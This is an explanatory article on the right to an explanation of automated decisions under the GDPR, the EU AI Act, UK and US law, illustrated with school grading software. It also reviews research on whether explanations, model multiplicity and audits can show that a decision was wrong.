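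Two EU laws set most of these duties. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers personal data whatever technology an organisation uses. The AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, not every automated decision-making system falls under the Act. If staff wrote the school's early-warning formula by hand, it would probably not count as an AI system, but the GDPR would still apply because the formula uses a student's attendance and marks.

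### Did the GDPR contain a right to explanation?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include its own safeguards.

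Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to request and receive from the organisation "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision of this kind, and about its likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide similar information without being asked.

The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, a paragraph of the law's preamble, and not in any of these articles. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create rights by themselves. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that it did not, because the articles required only a general description of a system, which an organisation could write before it had decided anyone's case. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed, arguing that information is meaningful only if it helps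 people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), addressed the question in two cases about credit scores. One of them, *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sends the result to lenders. SCHUFA argued that the lenders made the decisions. But if only a lender's refusal counted as a decision, applicants could not have found out how their scores were calculated, because SCHUFA would have decided nothing and so would not have had to tell them, and the lender generally would not have known.

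The CJEU closed this gap by ruling that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a ban with exceptions. The ban applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

The CJEU then settled the older dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), holding that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making worked and of its result. Its main reason, close to Selbst and Powles's argument, was that people cannot properly contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it.

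### What the court will accept

The Austrian case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had assessed her, it said it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. The score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite.

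An expert appointed by a Vienna court drew up a list of what the firm should disclose:

- the customer's data that went into each factor;
- the mathematical formula for the score;
- the value the firm had given her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores the firm had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the firm's account was true.

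The CJEU held that a person is entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must let them understand which of their personal data the system used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not follow it. An organisation cannot use a system's complexity as a reason not to explain it.

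A school that sent a student a file of network weights would therefore fail this test. It would do much better to say, "We scored you on attendance and quiz marks. You had low results on both, and better results on either would have prevented the flag." The court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. Wachter and colleagues proposed this kind of counterfactual explanation, but the court left the Austrian judges to decide whether one would be enough in that case.

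Because of the word "actually", a convincing explanation that does not describe how the system reached its result would not meet the court's standard. The law therefore requires explanations to be faithful as well as plausible. Whether the available methods can provide faithful explanations, and whether a student could tell if they did, are separate questions.

The court did not adopt the expert's proposal for checking the explanation against other people's scores. It pointed out that people can check their own data under the ordinary right of access, also in Article 15. If the school had recorded hospital appointments as truancy, the student would have to find the mistake in their attendance record, not in the explanation.

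Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally refused access that would compromise one. The CJEU ruled that a country cannot decide the matter in advance like this. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. A vendor can therefore still keep some of its method secret from a student, if the authority or court agrees.

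### Which school software is high-risk?

The AI Act regulates products much as safety law regulates lifts and toys. Most of its duties fall on providers, which develop systems, and deployers, which use them. They apply mainly to high-risk systems, many of which the Act identifies by their use. Annex III, reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, lists four uses in education and vocational training:

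- determining admission or access, or assigning people to institutions;
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning;
- assessing the level of education that a person will receive or be able to access;
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests and detecting it.

Software that grades essays clearly falls under the evaluation of learning outcomes. An early-warning score is harder to classify. If a school uses it to decide who moves to a lower track, it helps determine the level of education those students receive. If the school only offers extra lessons to flagged students, the provider could argue that predicting failure is not evaluating what students have learned. A parent could answer that the score uses quiz marks and steers what the student does next.

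A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or checks work a person has already finished. Software that compares a teacher's completed marks with earlier ones and flags unusual grades for the teacher to review might qualify. Software that proposes the grade probably would not, because it influences the result.

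This exemption is never available for profiling, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their behaviour or reliability. An early-warning score is profiling, so its provider cannot claim the exemption if the score falls under one of the four education uses. Providers that do claim the exemption must record their reasons before they sell the system. They must also register the system and show their assessment to regulators on request.

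The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared after that date, for consultation, and was still listed as a draft on the Commission's website in September. The Commission also published ethical guidelines for educators on AI and data in 2022 and updated them in 2026. These are advice for schools and do not add to their legal duties or change what counts as high-risk.

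Schools may not use some AI systems at all. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists emotion recognition in education among the banned practices. The ban has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Outside these exceptions, software that judges students' moods from their faces is unlawful even if the vendor explains it well.

### Who owes what to whom

The main duties to provide information about a high-risk system are:

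| Provision | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | Instructions for interpreting and using the output |
| Article 14 | Provider | People overseeing the system | A design that lets them understand, override and stop it |
| Article 26 | Deployer | People affected | Notice that the system helps make decisions about them |
| Article 27 | Some deployers | National regulator | An assessment of the risks to people's rights |
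| Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider | Regulators | Technical documentation |
| Article 86 | Deployer | People affected | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Article 13 requires a provider to make its system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well it works for particular groups of people. A school could learn from the instructions that grading software is less accurate for students writing in a second language.

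Article 13 requires the instructions to describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable". It does not require every system to come with SHAP values or any other particular kind of explanation, and it does not define what it means to interpret an output. A provider could argue that a teacher can interpret a proposed grade by reading the marking criteria and the error rates, even if nobody can trace how the network reached it, though a stricter regulator might disagree.

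Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, and ignore or reverse its output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 26 requires the school to follow the system's instructions, choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months where the school controls them. These rules require conditions in which a teacher could catch a mistake, but no evidence that teachers catch many, and the experiments on overreliance suggest that catching many is much harder to achieve.

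Article 27 applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, so it covers most schools. Before first using a high-risk system, these organisations must assess how they will use it, whom it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how they will handle complaints. They report the results to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. Students have no general right to read the full assessment.

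Under Annex IV, the provider's technical documentation covers the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises, where the training data came from, and how the provider tested accuracy and possible discrimination. It does not have to explain an individual student's grade. *High-risk AI systems*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the provider must prepare this documentation before the system goes on the market.

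Providers of AI systems for education assess their own compliance, so no outside body has to read the documentation before a school starts using the product. A market surveillance authority can request it later. Under the 2026 amendments, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can get the documentation through that authority when they need it for their work. Students who suspect that grading software discriminates might therefore do better to complain to an equality body than to ask the vendor for its files.

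### What moved to December 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of these duties shortly before they were due to apply. For the uses listed in Annex III, it moved the start date of Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III (Articles 6 to 27) from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, except for the Commission's duty to publish guidelines. Technical standards and many of the national enforcement authorities were late.

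Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the postponement does not mention. By the wording of the Act, the right to an explanation has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, also takes the view that the amendments do not change any dates they do not specifically address.

It is less clear whether anyone can use the right yet. Article 86 covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III, but the rule in Article 6 that classifies them as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A student could argue that the right can already be used, because Article 86 refers directly to the list and so it is clear which systems are covered.

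The transitional rule in Article 111 is a bigger obstacle. As amended, it applies the Act to high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this would exclude every AI system now used in education from Article 86 until at least December 2027. The European Union described the rule as a grace period for providers to prepare, which is some reason to doubt that it was meant to suspend a right against schools. Until a court or regulator settles the point, a student can cite Article 86 but cannot count on it.

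Under the grace period, a vendor that has lawfully sold one copy of a grading system before December 2027 can keep selling the same design to other schools without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, which should include state schools, must still comply by 2 August 2030, but systems intended only for private schools have no such deadline. Grading software built on a chatbot may lose this protection sooner because vendors often replace the underlying model, though it is uncertain which updates would be significant enough to end it.

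Article 4 already requires schools that use AI to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but schools do not have to guarantee that any particular teacher reaches a given standard. The 2026 amendments weakened this duty, which used to require organisations to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy.

### A grade that a teacher confirms

Suppose grading software reads a student's final essay and proposes a C. The teacher confirms it, and the grade counts towards university admission. The school is the deployer under the AI Act and is responsible for the student's data under the GDPR.

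An important grade like this probably affects the student significantly enough for Article 22 of the GDPR, although a weekly homework mark would not. Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it may not apply if a teacher confirms the grade. European data protection authorities say in guidelines revised in 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 with a token human check. The person checking must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data.

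If the teacher approves each grade in 30 seconds, the student has a strong argument that the software made the decision. The school would then need one of the three exceptions to use the software this way. If the teacher reads the essay, compares it with the marking criteria and then agrees with the C, Article 22 almost certainly does not apply.

Many cases will fall in between. A teacher might skim the essay, see the proposed C and find it reasonable. That is more than a token check, but the software still strongly influenced the grade. The student could cite *SCHUFA* and argue that the proposed grade was itself a decision, because the teacher drew strongly on it.

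The argument is reasonable but might not succeed. In *SCHUFA*, one company calculated the score and another used it, so the applicant could not get the information from either. But a school's vendor usually processes data on the school's behalf, and the school can require it to supply an explanation. A judge might therefore find no similar gap in access to information and consider only what the teacher did.

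If the student loses that argument, they also lose the GDPR right to an explanation of the logic and the Article 22 right to contest the grade. The word "solely" therefore leaves a gap where schools are most likely to use grading software, in cases where a teacher has the final say but often follows the software's suggestion. In *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, the barristers' chambers Cloisters describes the word as a long-standing concern.

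The Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22, but this would not close the gap because the article would still cover only decisions based solely on automated processing. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the AI amendments were one part of a wider package from November 2025. Another part, the proposed changes to the GDPR, would turn Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions for making them, and would make the contract exception easier to use. The AI amendments adopted in July 2026 left Article 22 unchanged.

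The student keeps the ordinary right to see their data, no matter how much of the grading the teacher did. The court ruled in 2017, in a case about an Irish accountancy exam, that a candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments are personal data. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, it also treated data that an organisation generates about a person as personal data. So the student can probably obtain both the software's proposed grade and the teacher's comments. These would not explain the C, but they would show whether the teacher had changed the proposed grade. A school could also publish how often its teachers change proposed grades. If they had changed none out of 400, it would be hard to believe that they were checking each one carefully.

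The AI Act does not have the same gap. Article 86 covers a decision that the deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, so it includes grades that a teacher has confirmed. The student must consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, which include the right to education. The school must then explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. It might write:

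"The software proposed a C because it scored the essay low for evidence. Your teacher read the essay, agreed that two of the four main claims had no source, and confirmed the grade."

This could satisfy Article 86 even though it does not explain how the network assessed the evidence. The school must explain its own decision, much as Robbins argued it should. But the letter must be true, so if the teacher did not read the essay, the school must say that it adopted the software's grade. The student can then also rely on Article 22 of the GDPR.

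Once the AI Act's duties are fully in effect, the student's rights would look like this:

| Right | No teacher involved | Teacher approves without reading | Teacher reads and decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of their data (GDPR) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An explanation of the logic (GDPR) | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
| Safeguards such as human review (GDPR) | Yes | Probably | No |
| Notice that the school uses the system (AI Act) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
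| The system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act) | Where the GDPR does not already provide it | Where the GDPR does not already provide it | Yes |

The AI Act's right to an explanation, in Article 86, applies only where the GDPR does not already provide one. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, has published an argument that Article 86 may have limited practical effect for this reason and because it covers only high-risk systems. It may have more effect than that, though, because the GDPR probably does not cover the common case in which a teacher confirms a grade proposed by an AI system.

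Another weakness of Article 86 is that it gives no right to have the decision changed. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in its position paper *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under the article must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That would be a sensible interpretation, but the article does not require a school to have an appeal process, so the student would have to use the school's own procedure or national education law.

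### The United Kingdom

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after it left the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version. The old article banned significant decisions made entirely by machine, with some exceptions. The new rules, which have applied since February 2026, allow most of these decisions. Strict limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

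In return, people significantly affected by such a decision get safeguards. The organisation must give them information about the decision, let them respond to it, and let them obtain human intervention and contest it. These rules apply to schools and universities as well as other organisations that use personal data.

UK law defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the result. This makes it clearer that a teacher simply approving an automated grade is not enough. But if the teacher's involvement is meaningful, the grade falls outside the safeguards for solely automated decisions, and the UK has no general equivalent of Article 86 of the EU AI Act.

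### The United States

The United States has no general federal right to an explanation of an automated decision. Some states have begun to create one.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have required organisations to give people the principal reasons for an adverse decision, but the state replaced it before it took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, applies from January 2027 and mainly requires organisations to tell people when automated technology is involved and to explain adverse results to them. Like the 2024 law, it covers access to education, so a rejected applicant is much more likely to benefit than a student who disputes an ordinary grade.

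California's privacy regulator has issued rules on automated decisions, and businesses must comply with the rules from January 2027. People can ask a business how its technology reached a decision about them, and can often opt out of its use. The rules cover admission to educational programmes, the award of credentials such as diplomas, and suspensions and expulsions.

These rules have two large gaps for students. They apply only to for-profit businesses that are above a certain size or handle data in certain ways, so they do not bind public schools or most universities. They also cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. If a teacher understands the proposed grade, reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change it, the rules would not apply. California's rules therefore have much the same problem as the GDPR when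 a teacher confirms a grade.

American credit law avoids the problem of establishing how much a human contributed to a decision, because the duty to explain is the same whether a loan officer, a simple formula or a neural network made it. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific principal reasons, or tell them that they can request those reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

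The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, published circulars in 2022 and 2023 explaining that lenders could not escape this duty by using complex algorithms. It withdrew them in May 2025, removing its official guidance on how the duty applies to AI. The duty remains because it comes from the statute and the regulation.

The credit law covers a student who applies for a private loan, but not one who disputes a grade or an admissions decision. A similar rule for grades would require the school to give specific reasons for the C, whether or not the teacher had read the essay.

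## Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

A student who knows why the school flagged them may still think the flag is a mistake. Recourse will not help them, because it presupposes that the decision was right. They need contestability, the ability to show that a decision was wrong and get it reversed. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) set out what a person would have to show and conclude that the usual explanations do not provide it.

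### Levels of contestability

Suppose a university knows only its applicants' entrance-test scores and admits those whose chance of passing the course is above 50 per cent. It might turn away someone who would have passed, although only 30 per cent of people with that score do. The university made a mistake, but nobody could have known it from the score. It might also turn away someone whose score gives a 60 per cent chance, because its model underestimates that chance or a clerk typed the wrong score. Freiesleben and colleagues separate these cases from two weaker ones.

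| Level | What the person can show |
|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision was wrong about the facts: the rejected applicant would have passed, or the accused student did not cheat |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision does not fit the person's true data: most applicants with this score pass |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about some similar person |
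| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for some similar person, even if the decisions are right |

They argue that an institution should reverse a decision if the person affected can establish normative or epistemic contestability, because the decision then breaks the institution's own rules. An error about a similar person is much weaker evidence that the decision was wrong, since almost every model makes some errors.

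### When an explanation looks absurd

Some explanations conflict with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a large decision tree on German credit records. It rejected an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. Most people would expect a larger request to make approval less likely, so the applicant might well think this proves the refusal was wrong.

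A counterfactual explanation can show that a model makes an error in or near an applicant's case, but not that the applicant's own decision was wrong. A common-sense rule is that people with nearly identical data should get the same decision. If the rule holds for an applicant and a close counterfactual, and the model treats them differently, one of the two decisions must be wrong, but it could be the counterfactual's.

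The paper gives a counterexample that also applies to the university. Suppose an applicant's test score, x, is between 0 and 1 and equals their true chance of passing. For scores below 0.50, the model's estimate is 2x, twice the true chance.

| Score | True chance | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Admit |

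The applicant with 0.20 can rightly complain that the university admitted someone almost identical, but the mistake was admitting the other applicant, so the refusal stands. The rule also fails at any legitimate threshold, where nearly identical applicants, such as those with 0.49 and 0.51, should get different decisions. An applicant who sees only a counterfactual can't tell whether this is such a case.

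LIME provides even weaker evidence. For a score x of 0.50 or above, the model's estimate is 2 − 2x, so it falls as the score rises. LIME would show that a better test score counts against an applicant with 0.60, which is absurd. Yet although its estimates are wrong, the model correctly admits this applicant, with an estimate of 0.80, and everyone with a similar score.

The third method they examine, Anchors, looks for conditions under which a model nearly always makes the same decision. It might find that an early-warning model flags almost everyone who lives far from the school. A teacher who thinks students with perfect attendance should not be flagged would then know that the model is wrong about some students who live far away, but the student who complained may not be one of them.

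All three results assume that the common-sense rule is correct, but people's intuitions about statistics are often wrong. The proofs cover only these combinations of rules and methods, though Freiesleben and colleagues expect other explanations to do no better.

It may still be worth reporting that one of two decisions must be wrong, even if it is unclear which. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence good enough to start a review from evidence good enough to overturn a decision. In this case somebody should look at both decisions, which in a school may take a teacher only a few minutes.

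### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that go further. The simplest is a wrong entry in the student's record. Suppose the school entered another student's quiz marks, and the flagged student's own marks were good. The correct score is then 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30, below the threshold of 0.50, so the student should not have been flagged. This argument assumes that the formula is right, which the school can hardly deny while it uses the formula.

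To make the argument, students need to see the data the school used and find out what the score would be with the correct data. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to run the model on a limited number of inputs of their choice.

A counterfactual reveals this kind of mistake only by chance. A student who is told that better quiz marks would have prevented the flag will reply that her marks were good, but one who is told only about attendance will not discover the error. Huang and Grote make the same point about a mortgage applicant whose bank has the wrong figure for her debts, and they recommend that banks ask people to check their records.

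The second kind of evidence comes from the Rashomon set, the other models that perform about equally well. Suppose the vendor trains ten models in the same way, and six flag the student while four do not. If the student's data justify a flag, four of the ten are wrong, and if they do not, six are wrong. So at least four in ten are wrong about this student, whichever decision is correct. The general result is

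chance of error ≥ min(share of models that flag, share that do not)

which gives an estimated lower bound of min(0.6, 0.4) = 0.4.

The theorem assumes that the student's data are correct and that the school's model is a random draw from the same process as the others, so the school has no good reason to prefer it. The 0.4 is a minimum for how often models trained this way would misjudge the student, not the chance that this particular flag is wrong. If the data justify a flag, the school's flag is correct however many other models disagree.

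Ten models also give only a rough estimate. Their agreement proves little, because if all ten were trained on the same faulty records, they could all be wrong while the bound was zero. Someone must also choose the models without looking at the student's case, or the vendor could pick ones that agree. Even so, when the models split six to four, chance in training largely determines the result, which seems a good reason to let a teacher decide.

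The third kind, overruling evidence, is relevant information that the model never had. Suppose software estimates a 0.60 probability that a student cheated on an essay, and the school accuses anyone above 0.50. The student then produces handwritten notes, early drafts and a version history that shows three weeks of gradual changes. If such evidence is five times as common among honest students as among cheats, the odds of cheating fall from 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 to 0.3, a probability of about 0.23, so the school should drop the accusation.

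In practice nobody knows the number five, so the student has to persuade a person that the drafts matter. A student whose attendance was low because of hospital appointments also has to persuade someone. The attendance record is accurate, but a letter from the hospital gives the school a reason to interpret it differently.

An explanation can help here by showing people what they need to rebut. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a model predicts that a vegan is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual explanation says that his risk would not be high if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets can cause fatigue through a lack of iron. But this man has thalassaemia, a blood condition in which people tend to have too much iron, so the usual link between a vegan diet and fatigue does not apply to him. The counterfactual shows him that the prediction relies on his diet, but he needs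 some medical knowledge to recognise why that is a weakness in his case.

Freiesleben and colleagues think EU data protection law arguably already gives people access to all three kinds of evidence, though this is their interpretation and not a court's ruling.

### When a counterfactual may be enough

Huang and Grote also describe cases where a counterfactual could be sufficient grounds for challenging a decision. A rejected job applicant who would have got an interview if they had been white, with everything else the same, has a strong case for demanding that the employer revoke the decision.

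This is consistent with the proofs because Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out ethical objections. They ask whether a decision fits the institution's own rules and the available evidence, not whether the rules are fair. Their framework would not help a student in England in 2020 who objected that earlier students' results should never have limited their own grade.

The applicant must also receive the right counterfactual. A model might reject a black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. With n yes-or-no characteristics, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of changes to check, which is 3 for two characteristics and 31 for five. The employer has little reason to volunteer a counterfactual that would embarrass it.

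Huang and Grote would therefore let people choose their own queries, with help from the kind of expert adviser that Vredenburgh proposes. This would require paying advisers and limiting the number of queries to protect the model and other people's data. Huang and Grote accept that these drawbacks may sometimes outweigh the benefits, but they warn against treating counterfactuals without such support as a cheap solution.

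### Explanations from an interested party

When someone challenges a decision, the organisation that provides the explanation is often the one they are accusing. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish this from cooperative settings, in which everyone wants the same thing. A school and a developer looking for faults in an early-warning system both benefit from a good explanation. But a vendor whose software wrongly flagged a student for cheating would prefer an explanation that is hard to dispute.

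The vendor would have many explanations to choose from. On German credit records with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals from one model also changed the decision of another model that had originally made the same decision. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each model.

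With so many defensible choices, a provider can make an explanation look harmless. Bordt and colleagues conclude that such explanations cannot settle a dispute, because a complicated model has no single true reason to compare them with.

A regulator could at least check whether an explanation is consistent with the model, but only by running the model on inputs the regulator chooses. Bordt and colleagues argue that once the regulator can do this, the explanation is useless, because the regulator can test the model for discrimination directly.

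A vendor's explanation can contain claims worth testing, so "useless" is a little too strong. If the vendor writes that length does not affect essay grades, a regulator can pad some essays and see whether their grades change. A false claim would be evidence against the vendor. Still, Bordt and colleagues are right that the regulator should design the test, and a student who has only the vendor's explanation can't run one.

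### Would two auditors agree?

A regulator with access to a model's weights could look for the cause of a decision inside the network, using the circuits described earlier. But an audit is of little use if a second auditor with the same model and tools would reach a different conclusion. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, which had to choose the right name to finish a sentence such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to".

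Finding a circuit involves many choices, such as how to disable part of the model and how to measure the effect. Mahale took options for seven of these choices from published work and ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim of the kind a company might put in its technical documentation. Each claim stated whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers, and roughly how large the circuit was.

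The claims differed in 73.2 per cent of pairs. The most common claim, that the circuit was large and mainly in the early layers, came from 41.1 per cent of the successful combinations, and the next most common, that it was small and mainly in the late layers, came from 28.5 per cent. Two competent analysts could therefore have given a regulator contradictory accounts of the same behaviour.

Mahale proposes a rule, the filability criterion, for deciding whether a claim is stable enough to submit:

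π* ≥ 1 − α

π* is the share of combinations that produce the most common claim, and α is the share of disagreement that the regulator will tolerate. If α is 0.20, at least 80 per cent must agree, which is nearly twice the share Mahale found. The company would have to list every choice that a competent analyst could defend, with a source for each, and publish the program that turns circuits into claims. The regulator would not have to decide which choices were correct.

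The choice of how to measure a circuit's effect was the most influential, but the claims still differed in 59.4 per cent of pairs when Mahale compared only circuits found with the same measure. When Mahale limited the comparison to circuits of equal size, and to the layers they were in, 27.1 per cent of pairs still differed. Claims from random circuits of the same sizes disagreed more often, so the circuits did contain some information.

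The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale had planned a test on a second model but not yet run it. More than half of the combinations produced no circuit. These failures were spread unevenly across the four measures, so one measure accounts for 52 per cent of the results instead of the intended 25. The criterion also tests only whether methods agree, so methods with a shared bias could agree on a false claim and still meet it. A company could raise its score by listing fewer choices as defensible.

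Published research has had similar problems. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a network. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues call for shared auditing standards, which might require researchers to test their methods on random models and report cases where those methods fail. Until such standards exist, regulators should treat a circuit as a lead rather than as proof.

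### Tests, access and records

Regulators often need to find patterns across many decisions, which requires statistics. In the invented test of an early-warning system, the software flagged 50 of the 950 students who went on to pass. Suppose 200 of those 950 were studying in a second language.

| Students who passed | Total | Wrongly flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying in a second language | 200 | 30 | 15% |
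| All others | 750 | 20 | 2.7% |

The second-language students were more than five times as likely to get a mistaken flag, which no explanation of a single flag would show. The figures do not show what caused the difference or whether it is unlawful. The regulator should also compare how many failing students the system missed in each group, because a system that wrongly flags few students in one group may also be missing students there who need help.

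Auditors need access to the system to run their own tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that they should have at least black-box access, which lets them submit inputs and see the outputs. Black-box tests give them evidence about how the system behaves, and the same test still works if the vendor changes the type of network. This approach depends on the vendor giving auditors the version that schools use.

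*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024) argues that auditors need to do more than send a system inputs and see its outputs. With the weights, they can search more effectively for inputs that make the system fail, examine its internal workings and train it further. With the code, data and results of internal tests, they can see how the vendor built the system and decide where to look for faults. The paper also recommends that audit reports state what access the auditors had. Otherwise a school might place too much trust in a clean report from an auditor who had only sent the system a few hundred essays.

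Documentation can show things that queries and explanations cannot, such as why the vendor chose to predict exam failure and what it knew about errors before the sale. Fresz and colleagues cite an argument that explaining selected details of a model is different from disclosing the model, and that only disclosure allows proper scrutiny. They add that organisations may need to save explanations for later examination. A school should also keep the student's data, the threshold and the version of the model. Without these records, a student who appeals in June cannot check a decision made in March if the vendor updated its software in April.

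### Appeals and justification

Even strong evidence is useless unless somebody has the power to act on it. A teacher who hears an appeal can read the drafts or the hospital letter and change the decision, which no explanation method or table of error rates can do. But the teacher needs enough time to consider the evidence afresh.

Another proposal would require institutions to justify their decisions instead of explaining how the software reached its result. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, compares this to a judge's duty to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them. Polish courts may use expert opinions, but they cannot justify a judgment just by reporting that an expert decided the matter. Górski would expect the same of a bank that relies on a credit score.

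If a student disputed a C, the school would have to cite the marking criteria and the claims that lack a source. The student could challenge either without knowing how a neural network works.

However, a good justification does not show that the school treated everyone alike. If the software marks down essays in a regional dialect, a teacher may still defend one essay's C by pointing to two unsourced claims, while similar essays in standard English get a B. Górski suggests that language models could help write justifications, with logical rules as a safeguard. This could make the problem worse, because a chatbot can write a persuasive case for almost any grade. A school that relies on justifications should also test its software, for example by changing only the dialect of some essays and grading them again.

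### What explanations add to an audit

Auditors can still use attributions to help decide what to test, provided the auditors, not the vendor, choose the method and the baseline. Bordt and colleagues also accept that explanations are useful for finding faults when everyone involved shares that goal.

A counterfactual can go further and show that a decision depended on a student's sex, if the auditor confirms on the real system that changing only the student's sex changes the result. Group statistics can then show whether the problem is widespread.

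Students can use explanations in a similar way, to find out which entries in their record to check.
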